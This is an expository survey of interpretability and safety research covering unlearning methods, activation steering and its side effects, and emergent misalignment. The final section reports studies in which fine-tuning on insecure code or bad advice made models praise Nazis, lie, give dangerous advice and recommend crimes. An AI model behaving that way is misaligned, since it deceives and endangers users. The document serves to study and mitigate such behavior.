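Facts within the forget set are also entangled with one another, and this seems to affect which of them a model can still recall. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, unlearned the world of Harry Potter, and separately facts about US senators, from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They built a graph that links names appearing together in the source texts, then scored each question by adding up a value for every mention of a name in the graph. A mention of a central figure counts as 1, and the value falls by 15 percent for each link between the name and the nearest central figure.

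The study compared two unlearning methods. WHP trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the facts. GA+KL combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty on retained text.

| Model | Correlation between a question's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Well-connected facts were still the most likely to survive WHP, which suggests that WHP mainly suppresses the answers, but they were the least likely to survive GA+KL. Shah and colleagues explain that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many others in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. They also found that questions about well-connected facts were more likely to get fabricated answers after GA+KL.

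To test for causation, they reworded questions to name more of the people and things involved. Recall on low-scoring questions rose from 11 to 69 percent under WHP and fell from 13 to 4 percent under GA+KL. The added names may have acted as clues, which weakens this evidence. Other results in the paper also fit poorly with a reversal under GA+KL. Before the rewording, recall under GA+KL was 13 percent on low-scoring questions and 37 percent on high-scoring ones, the opposite of what a negative correlation would produce. Framing a question as a request from an authority gave the highest average scores, yet it raised recall under GA+KL by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and topic.

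### Keeping forget updates away from retained knowledge

One remedy is to remove the part of each unlearning step that harms retained knowledge. If $g_r$ is the gradient of the loss on a retained example, a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ changes that loss by about $g_r \cdot \Delta\theta$. To first order, the loss on every retained example stays the same exactly when $\Delta\theta$ is perpendicular to every $g_r$. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version of "perpendicular" that accounts for how the optimizer rescales gradients. Its method, GU, projects each forgetting step to make it perpendicular in this sense.

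Suppose the only retained gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the proposed step is $0.1 \times (0.6, 0.8)$. To first order, this step would change the retained loss by 0.06. GU removes the step's first component, leaving $0.1 \times (0, 0.8)$, which has no first-order effect on the retained loss.

Unlike an exact null-space projection, GU protects retained knowledge only when the steps are small, because the curvature of the loss surface leaves a change in the loss proportional to the square of the step size. When retention is measured by KL divergence from the original model, the gradient starts at zero, so the first-order condition initially gives no protection. GU also estimates the retained gradients from small batches, so it may fail to protect knowledge that those batches don't cover.

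In practice, the results are often good but uneven. Zhou and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, and measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete a memorized answer after seeing less of it. They removed 5 percent of the authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Adding GU lowered extraction strength on the forgotten authors from 0.25 to 0.11 and raised it on the retained ones from 0.61 to 0.80. With ordinary NPO, adding GU made both forgetting and retention slightly worse.

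Protecting other knowledge can undo much of the forgetting, as happened in a test on hazardous cybersecurity questions. WGA lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these questions from 44.5 to 24.6 percent, but the model's MMLU score also fell from 58.5 to 25.5, about what guessing would give. With GU, the MMLU score was 55.0, but accuracy on the hazardous questions was 38.2 percent.

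Projection can also fail when it preserves only an average. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retained data into an adjacent set, which resembles the forget set, and a remote set. Its method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on the remote set steady. It then repairs performance on the adjacent set, using projection to keep the average loss on the forget set from changing. Ordinary projection kept that average stable, but accuracy on the forget set rose again.

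Two forgotten examples are enough to see why. If both have a loss of 4 and the repair changes the losses to 0.1 and 7.9, the average is still 4, but the model now gets the first example right. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalize changes in the distribution of losses, measured by the Wasserstein-2 distance:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i(\bar a_i - \bar b_i)^2}.$$

Here $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the losses before and after the repair, each sorted by size. In the example, the distance is 3.9, although the average hasn't changed.

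Cheng and colleagues tested the method on classifiers, including RoBERTa-base, a small language model trained to label sentences as toxic or normal. It had learned from biased training data to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, and the goal was to unlearn those labels. The share of such test sentences that it labeled as normal fell from 78 to 14 percent. Accuracy on harmless sentences about the same group fell from 95 to 86 percent, even though the method had a labeled set of such sentences to protect. Accuracy on other sentences barely changed. Cheng and colleagues did not report tests on models that generate text.

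### Does it help to know where the knowledge is stored?

Another remedy is to find the parameters that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in controlled experiments and concluded that updating only the parameters a localization method selects does not reliably improve knowledge removal.

That could mean location doesn't matter, or that localization methods pick the wrong parameters. Nobody knows which parameters are the right ones in an ordinary model, so Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal records, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's random 5 percent of the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the records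 to forget and three the records to keep.

Each unlearning method's score was the chance that a weight holding the records to forget showed more sign of change than a weight elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than random. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the best score of the existing methods, but it was only 0.515, although SimNPO was nearly the best at suppressing the addresses. AlphaEdit had trouble separating similar records, and stronger settings erased the records to keep almost as fast as those to forget.

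An "oracle" that was given the right weights and changed only those scored 0.915, which its design nearly guaranteed. More informatively, it also had the best overall forgetting and retention, using a very simple objective. It leaked the fewest email addresses when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other records and then questioned them up to 200 times per person. SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses.

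These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because accurate locations can help even if existing methods may not find them. The oracle's advantage may also be smaller in an ordinary model, where the same weights could store both kinds of record and no set of weights would be safe to change.

Some evidence from ordinary models is more favorable to localization. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) located parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly deleting them removed the knowledge. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes targeting the layers that look a fact up, because a model could extract the fact in another way if it were still present in the activations. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position and treats location as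 one piece of evidence when choosing which parameters to update.

### Separating knowledge during pretraining

Before a model learns a body of knowledge, a developer can also decide which weights will store it. This was the original purpose of SGTM. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes the knowledge stored there.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two ways of filtering the training data. A weak filter removed biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other topics, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. Its final performance on the neighboring topics was between that of the two filtered models. It had therefore learned some of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removes, but had learned less biology from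 articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did.

This works because text about the reserved topic tends to update the reserved weights even when it is unlabeled. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and reserved weights for Spanish, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

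Recovering the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering, but SGTM made training on general topics about 5 to 6 percent less efficient. The largest model tested had only 254 million parameters, and Shilov and colleagues measured its loss on text, not its ability to answer questions. They expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Because the developer has to choose the topic before pretraining, SGTM can't help with a later request to delete one person's data.

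## Does steering a model's activations change only the intended behavior?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so a developer can adjust it or switch it off at any time. While it is on, the standard method acts on every text the model processes. The developer chooses a behavior to target, such as being concise, but experiments show that many other behaviors change too.

### How a steering vector is made

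Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use the common difference-of-means recipe. For each behavior, they take about 50 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair, $x_p^+$, expresses the behavior, and the other, $x_p^-$, suppresses it. They record the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last token of each prompt in one layer, then compute

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\big(h(x_p^+)-h(x_p^-)\big),\qquad v=\frac{\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|}.$$

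Subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common, such as their topic, and averaging reduces what is specific to one pair. The software then replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha\bar n v$ at every token of the prompt and the answer. $\bar n$ is the typical length of the layer's vectors, so $\alpha = 0.05$ adds a vector 5 percent of that length.

A weight edit shifts each value in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the edited key, but plain steering adds the same vector $\alpha\bar n\,v$ to $h$ on every input, relevant or not. Suppose a later part of the model detects some other behavior by taking the dot product of $h$ with a vector $r$. Steering changes this product by $\alpha\bar n\,(r\cdot v)$ on every input, which is zero only if $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular.

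### Side effects among 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affects the others. The behaviors cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on 96 prompts, which ranged from bug fixes to angry complaints. For each behavior and prompt, they sampled four responses at each of five steering strengths, or about 128,000 responses per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

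For each prompt $p$, they fitted a straight line to the score of behavior $j$ as the strength of steering toward behavior $i$ increased. If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of that line and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths, the side effect is

$$\Delta_{ij}=w_i\cdot\frac{1}{96}\sum_p\hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

These numbers form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. Of the 67 behaviors, 52 changed reliably when steered in each Gemma model, and 47 did in Qwen.

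Depending on the model, 33 to 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behavior. These are some of the largest in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behavior | Measured behavior | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defenses to code | Taking initiative | +0.92 |
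| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Writing punchy copy | −0.89 |

The median significant effect was much smaller, at 0.20 to 0.25 points. These figures measure the change from the strongest suppression to the strongest amplification, so steering an ordinary model in one direction would change scores by about half as much. In a small check, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The side effects therefore come from the particular directions that represent behaviors.

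The scores depend on the judge model. A second judge from another model family ranked responses almost identically (correlation 0.93), but a human rater agreed less consistently. On the 15 behaviors most important to the results, the correlation between the rater and the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. It met the researchers' standard of 0.70 on only four of them.

A single pattern in the side effects accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix. It ranges from terse responses to ones in which the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up explanations step by step. A vector meant to make a model explain its policies can therefore make it more talkative in general. The judge's scores for unsteered responses don't show a pattern nearly this strong, so steering seems to produce it. But roughly half of the significant side effects remain largely unchanged after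 the pattern is removed.

### Why similar vectors don't predict side effects

A quick way to check whether a steering vector will change other behaviors is to compute its cosine similarity to the vectors for those behaviors. If the similarity is close to zero, the vector supposedly won't change them.

The side effects of steering are not symmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviors significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. Similarity, like any symmetric measure, gives the same number for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A, so it cannot predict both signs correctly in those cases.

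Steering toward behavior A can strengthen behavior B even when steering toward B weakens A, because later layers transform the steering vectors. Suppose the vectors for A and B are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and later layers turn them into $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. If the first number determines how strongly the model shows A and the second how strongly it shows B, steering toward A raises B by 0.5, while steering toward B lowers A by 0.5. The original vectors have a cosine similarity of zero, so someone comparing only those vectors would expect neither effect.

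Asymmetry can't be the whole explanation, since most pairs have matching signs and cosine similarity still predicts side effects poorly overall. It explained 6 percent of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several variants reached 23 percent, and the best variant differed by model. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similarly weak link in a separate test of four models. Across 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the effect of steering one behavior on another was 0.29. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04.

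Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity isn't evidence that a vector is safe. They also cite earlier work in which making steering vectors perpendicular to one another didn't stop them from interfering.

Similarity is more useful for predicting a vector's side effects, because two similar vectors tend to have similar effects on other behaviors. When Ong and colleagues predicted a new vector's side effects by copying those of the most similar vector they had already measured, the rank correlation with the true effects was 0.47 to 0.52. This method requires a cross-effect matrix for the model, which takes a lot of work to build.

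### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues also developed a forecast that needs only ordinary responses, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. They record the activations at the layer where steering would happen and at another layer four or five layers later. For each behavior $j$, they train a linear probe $r_j$ that estimates the judge's score from the later activations. They also fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast for steering behavior $i$ is then

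$$\hat M_{ij}=(A v_i)\cdot r_j.$$

In the two-number example, $A$ is the transformation that turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,0.5)$, and each probe reads one of the two numbers. The forecast can be asymmetric because it uses a vector for the steered behavior and a probe for the measured one.

To test the forecast, they predicted effects for behaviors whose measurements they had held out, using only behaviors the probes could recognize reliably. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68 percent of cases in Gemma-3-4B, 78 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 71 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 percent of the time.

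Cosine similarity got 66, 75 and 67 percent of the signs right on the same test, and the differences from the forecast were not statistically significant. But the forecast also covers behaviors for which no working steering vector exists. The best predictor of an effect's size was how much the measured behavior usually changes when other behaviors are steered, and calculating that again requires the matrix.

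At that cutoff, the forecast also identified only about a fifth of the largest side effects. A developer can use it to decide which behaviors to test first, but not to conclude that the rest are safe.

### How strong can steering be before it does damage?

Steering more weakly can reduce side effects, but it also weakens the intended change. Raj looked for the best compromise in four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. He steered each model in both directions on seven behaviors, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, for a total of 56 settings.

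For each setting, Raj first chose a layer where steering worked well. The next step was to find the strength $\alpha$ that changed the behavior most while satisfying

$$\min_k \mathrm{LCB}\big[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\big]\ge-\varepsilon.$$

$\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ (MMLU, ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag). LCB is the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for that change. The budget $\varepsilon$ was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no useful strength met the condition, the setting stayed unsteered. Raj then fixed the strengths and tested them on new questions.

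| Loss budget | Settings with any steering | Kept both behavior and capabilities | Share of steered settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Preserving capabilities was the main obstacle at the tightest budget. Of the 24 steered settings, 23 kept the intended behavior on new questions, but only nine stayed within the capability limit.

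Sampling error may explain some of those failures. Suppose steering flips 6 percent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half in each direction. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower bound on the change in accuracy is still more than one point below zero. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget may reject some harmless settings for this reason.

Steering that stayed within the budget on three benchmarks still harmed other abilities. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.6 percent on average, and accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell by 10.2 points. Because the math test had only 64 questions, the decline was clear in just 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity tended to rise more with stronger steering (a rank correlation of 0.82).

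In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found much less harm to reasoning. Across five steering methods and three models, reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. But their reasoning tests were multiple-choice, and they discarded any steering setting that changed the next-token distribution on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

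Even with the filter, steering changed other behaviors more than it changed reasoning, and exam scores alone would not have revealed those changes. Sycophancy and other social behaviors, moral judgments, and political views were among the most affected. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

Steering can also work on multiple-choice questions but fail in free-form answers. When Raj asked open-ended questions, steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. But hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08, on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Raj steered toward hallucination or away from it.

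### Is prompting more selective?

Asking for a behavior in the prompt often has fewer side effects than steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects overall. The overall comparison gives 11 measures equal weight, and some methods beat prompting on individual measures.

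The table shows three of the methods on Gemma-2-2B. DiffMean is the difference-of-means method, and A-PSR learns how strongly to steer each token. Each cell gives the result for English prompts, then for prompts in four other languages. The scales run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
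| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

With DiffMean, the intended effect was the same in other languages as in English, but both kinds of damage more than doubled. A developer who chose the steering strength using English prompts would have underestimated the damage. Prompting, however, has no adjustable strength, and its intended effect was smaller than A-PSR's.

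### Steering only when a detector fires

Conditional steering adds a gate, so that the vector applies only to some inputs. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method of this kind called CAST. It uses a second vector $c$, which they extract from prompts that should trigger the change and prompts that shouldn't. In simplified form, the steered activation is

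$$h'=h+g(h)\,\alpha v,\qquad g(h)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|\cos(h,c)|>\theta\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

CAST uses a search over the training prompts to choose the threshold $\theta$, the layer to check, and whether the gate opens above or below the threshold. Like the gates used in fact editing, this gate changes nothing while closed. Once it opens, CAST keeps steering for the rest of the text, so opening the gate by mistake even once can affect a whole answer.

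Lee and colleagues used CAST to make models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In the three models for which they list figures, refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points, but the models failed to refuse 9 to 17 percent of the harmful ones. The steering vector, rather than the gate that decides when to apply it, may have caused some of these failures. The reported rise in refusals of harmless requests probably underestimates the true effect, because the harmless test requests came from the same dataset as the harmless training prompts.

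The gate works less well when the categories are close in meaning. Lee and colleagues also tried to restrict models to a single category of request, and the restriction worked better for categories more distinct from the others. Siu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they steered against social bias. Their test prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, and the gate opened too often.

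For other targets, they found that gating usually gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. But a gate limits only which inputs receive the vector, and on those inputs the vector can still change other behaviors. After conditional steering against hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B gave more biased answers and did worse on moral questions.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this remaining damage by also choosing which of the activation's individual numbers to change. One filter selects only the numbers that reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. Another checks at each step whether a number's current value is more typical of unwanted text than of wanted text. For example, if a number averages 0 in wanted text and 2 in unwanted text, with equal spread, the method changes it only when it is above 1.

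They tested this on toxic text with CAST and with DSAS, whose gate varies continuously between 0 and 1. For each method, they report the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5 percent or lowering the MMLU result by more than 3 percent. These are the results for Gemma-3 4B:

| Method | Toxic continuations | Average probability of the correct MMLU answer | Wikipedia perplexity |
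|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.5% | 0.586 | 16.06 |
| CAST | 3.7% | 0.570 | 15.88 |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.1% | 0.569 | 15.70 |
| DSAS | 3.5% | 0.573 | 15.76 |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.5% | 0.569 | 16.54 |

GAPS removed much more of the toxicity with similar side effects. CAST's numbers for exam questions and Wikipedia text, in the last two columns, don't match the unsteered model's. They would match exactly if CAST's gate had stayed closed on those inputs, so a gate meant for toxic text was opening on at least some unrelated text.

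The method was less effective at removing a concept, such as babies or churches, from the models' writing. Within the same limits, 49 to 61 percent of the original mentions remained across the two models tested, even with GAPS.

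## Why does fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes change behavior everywhere?

The training data for a narrow task, like the text of a single edit, doesn't determine how a model will answer other questions. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a case where those answers changed drastically.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the answer didn't mention it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

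### Rates and controls

A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions but only 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the researchers chose the eight questions afterward because those questions showed interesting behavior. Many later experiments still use those eight.

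Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. In the other, the code was still insecure, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on either dataset gave almost no misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the second dataset still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that it depends on what an answer implies about the assistant's intentions, since supplying insecure code on request implies no malice.

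The difference between training on the original data and on the teaching version is less clear than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned when they worded the questions like the training requests. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found no advantage for the teaching version. Misalignment was 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on the original data and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the teaching version.

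### Other data and other models

Training on bad advice has a stronger effect than training on bad code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and math. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the sets of correct answers did. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the model trained on wrong car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

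Fine-tuning on insecure code has little effect on most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 of them on it, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became reliably more misaligned in both training runs. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 did. But the test includes prompts about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the medical training data, so some of that result may be the trained behavior itself rather than a broader change.

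### A persona the model already has

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to a *persona*, a kind of character the model learned to imitate from its pretraining text. They looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Theirs learned 2.1 million directions from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

They measured how much fine-tuning on wrong answers increased each direction's activity, then steered the model with each of the 1,000 directions that had increased most. The one that stood out was most active, in ordinary text, on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Its increase in activity also separated every misaligned model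 in the study from every aligned one.

The proposed mechanism is that fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a character who gives bad advice. This lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the training data more probable. It also makes the character's other behavior more probable, and a character who gives bad advice about cars probably gives bad advice about money too.

A single direction doesn't account for the whole effect. Steering with the toxic persona direction made the model recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while steering with a direction related to sarcasm did reduce its accuracy. Fine-tuning also weakens some directions. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, restoring certain weakened directions re-aligned the fine-tuned models, although suppressing many of the same directions did little to misalign the original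 model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that finding similar directions in separately trained models does not establish that the same components produce them.

Fine-tuning on text about villains does not seem to be enough to bring out such a persona. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced persona directions in four open models to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. This fits the idea that the training data has to show the assistant itself behaving badly.

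### Removing the persona during training

Wang and colleagues found their directions by studying models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead chose a set of directions before training any misaligned model, then tested whether the effect depended on them.

The method starts with a response that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote under a neutral prompt. The model reads this response twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as cautious. Because the response is the same both times, any difference in its activations comes from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used 12 such contrasts in each of four domains to extract a four-dimensional persona subspace for each domain. Persona subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.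 Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains (0.80), but only 18 percent of the shared persona subspace lay inside the shared style subspace.

If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the persona subspace, removing it from an activation $h$ gives

$$h' = h - UU^Th.$$

Nadaf applied this at three layers on every pass through the model during fine-tuning. Other experiments added the subspace to the original model, or removed it from the weight gradients instead.

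| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the original model, at the highest strength that kept answers coherent | 45.4% | 0.0% without it, none with a random vector |
| Remove it from weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |
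| Remove it from a fine-tuned model's activations as it answers | About a third fewer | No reduction with a random subspace |

This is good evidence that the misalignment forms through something the model already contained, but weaker evidence that the subspace represents misalignment in particular. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have carried much less of the model's activity, which would make removing it a milder intervention. However, the model's answers became more coherent when Nadaf removed the persona subspace, which is evidence against general damage.

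The removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior. A score for the trained bad advice was 0.90 after ordinary fine-tuning and zero with the removal. That score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two are not independent. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have eliminated the model's ability to represent any bad character.

It also isn't clear how much the model infers from the intentions behind its training data. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would change the relative probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. A step on insecure code shifted probability toward the misaligned answers about 7 percent more than a step on the teaching version did. But when Nadaf compared only the directions of the steps, ignoring their sizes, harmless chat produced a larger shift toward misaligned answers than insecure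 code did. Most of this initial shift is therefore unrelated to intent.

### Where a constraint has to act

Constraining weight changes to avoid a direction doesn't stop activations from moving along it. Suppose the persona direction is $(0,1)$. A constraint on the gradients stops a layer from learning to write along that direction, but the layer can still learn to add $(1,0)$. If a later layer already adds $(0.8, 0.6)$ when it receives $(1,0)$, the activation moves 0.6 along the persona direction. Removing the direction from the activations works regardless of which weights caused the movement. AlphaEdit's projection has a related limitation because its proof covers the output of one layer at a time.

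Nadaf's other measurements fit this explanation. In three published models trained on bad advice, the persona part made up only 0.3 percent of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. Nadaf also tried removing the persona subspace, after training, from the weights that write to the residual stream. Misaligned answers still became more probable at the same steering strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again from the edited model, about 97 percent of it lay in the space the edit was meant to clear.

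The comparison between activations and gradients isn't perfectly controlled, because the activation experiment trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient experiment only two. A constraint on weights might also work if it targeted better directions. Nadaf tried blocking changes in directions shared by the three published models' updates. Misalignment fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad adviser on request.

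The effect of constraining activations during training also depends on the kind of constraint. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a seven-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the steering by pushing the other way. A projection leaves nothing to compensate for, because it sets the activations' component along the direction to zero, however large it was.

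### Is a general change easier to learn than a narrow one?

The idea of a persona explains how misalignment can spread, but not why training produces a general change in behavior when one confined to medicine or code would fit the same data. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that the general change is easier to learn. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), it is more stable and requires a smaller adjustment to the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that it reaches a lower loss.

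For example, suppose a model is fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, and a layer represents medical requests as $(3,1)$ and all other requests as $(3,0)$. The first number represents what all requests share, and the second represents medicine. A weight vector $w$ raises the tendency to give bad advice by $w \cdot x$ on a request $x$, and training has to raise it by 1 on medical requests. The narrow solution is $w = (0,1)$, which has no effect on other requests. But gradient descent from zero moves along $(3,1)$ and stops at $(0.3, 0.1)$. This vector is less than a third as long as the narrow solution, and it raises the tendency on other requests by 0.9. That number is the overlap $p$ between the two kinds of request, as in a ROME edit with $C$ set to the identity.

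A penalty for changes on other requests can push training toward the narrow solution. If the penalty is dropped before the model fully fits the training data, every further step points along $(3,1)$ again. Soligo and colleagues saw something similar in real models. They suppressed broad misalignment with a KL penalty, but the misalignment returned after a small amount of training without the penalty.

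Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned at the same or lower training loss. They tried this on only one model and dataset, and changing the schedule may not be enough to make training reach a different solution.

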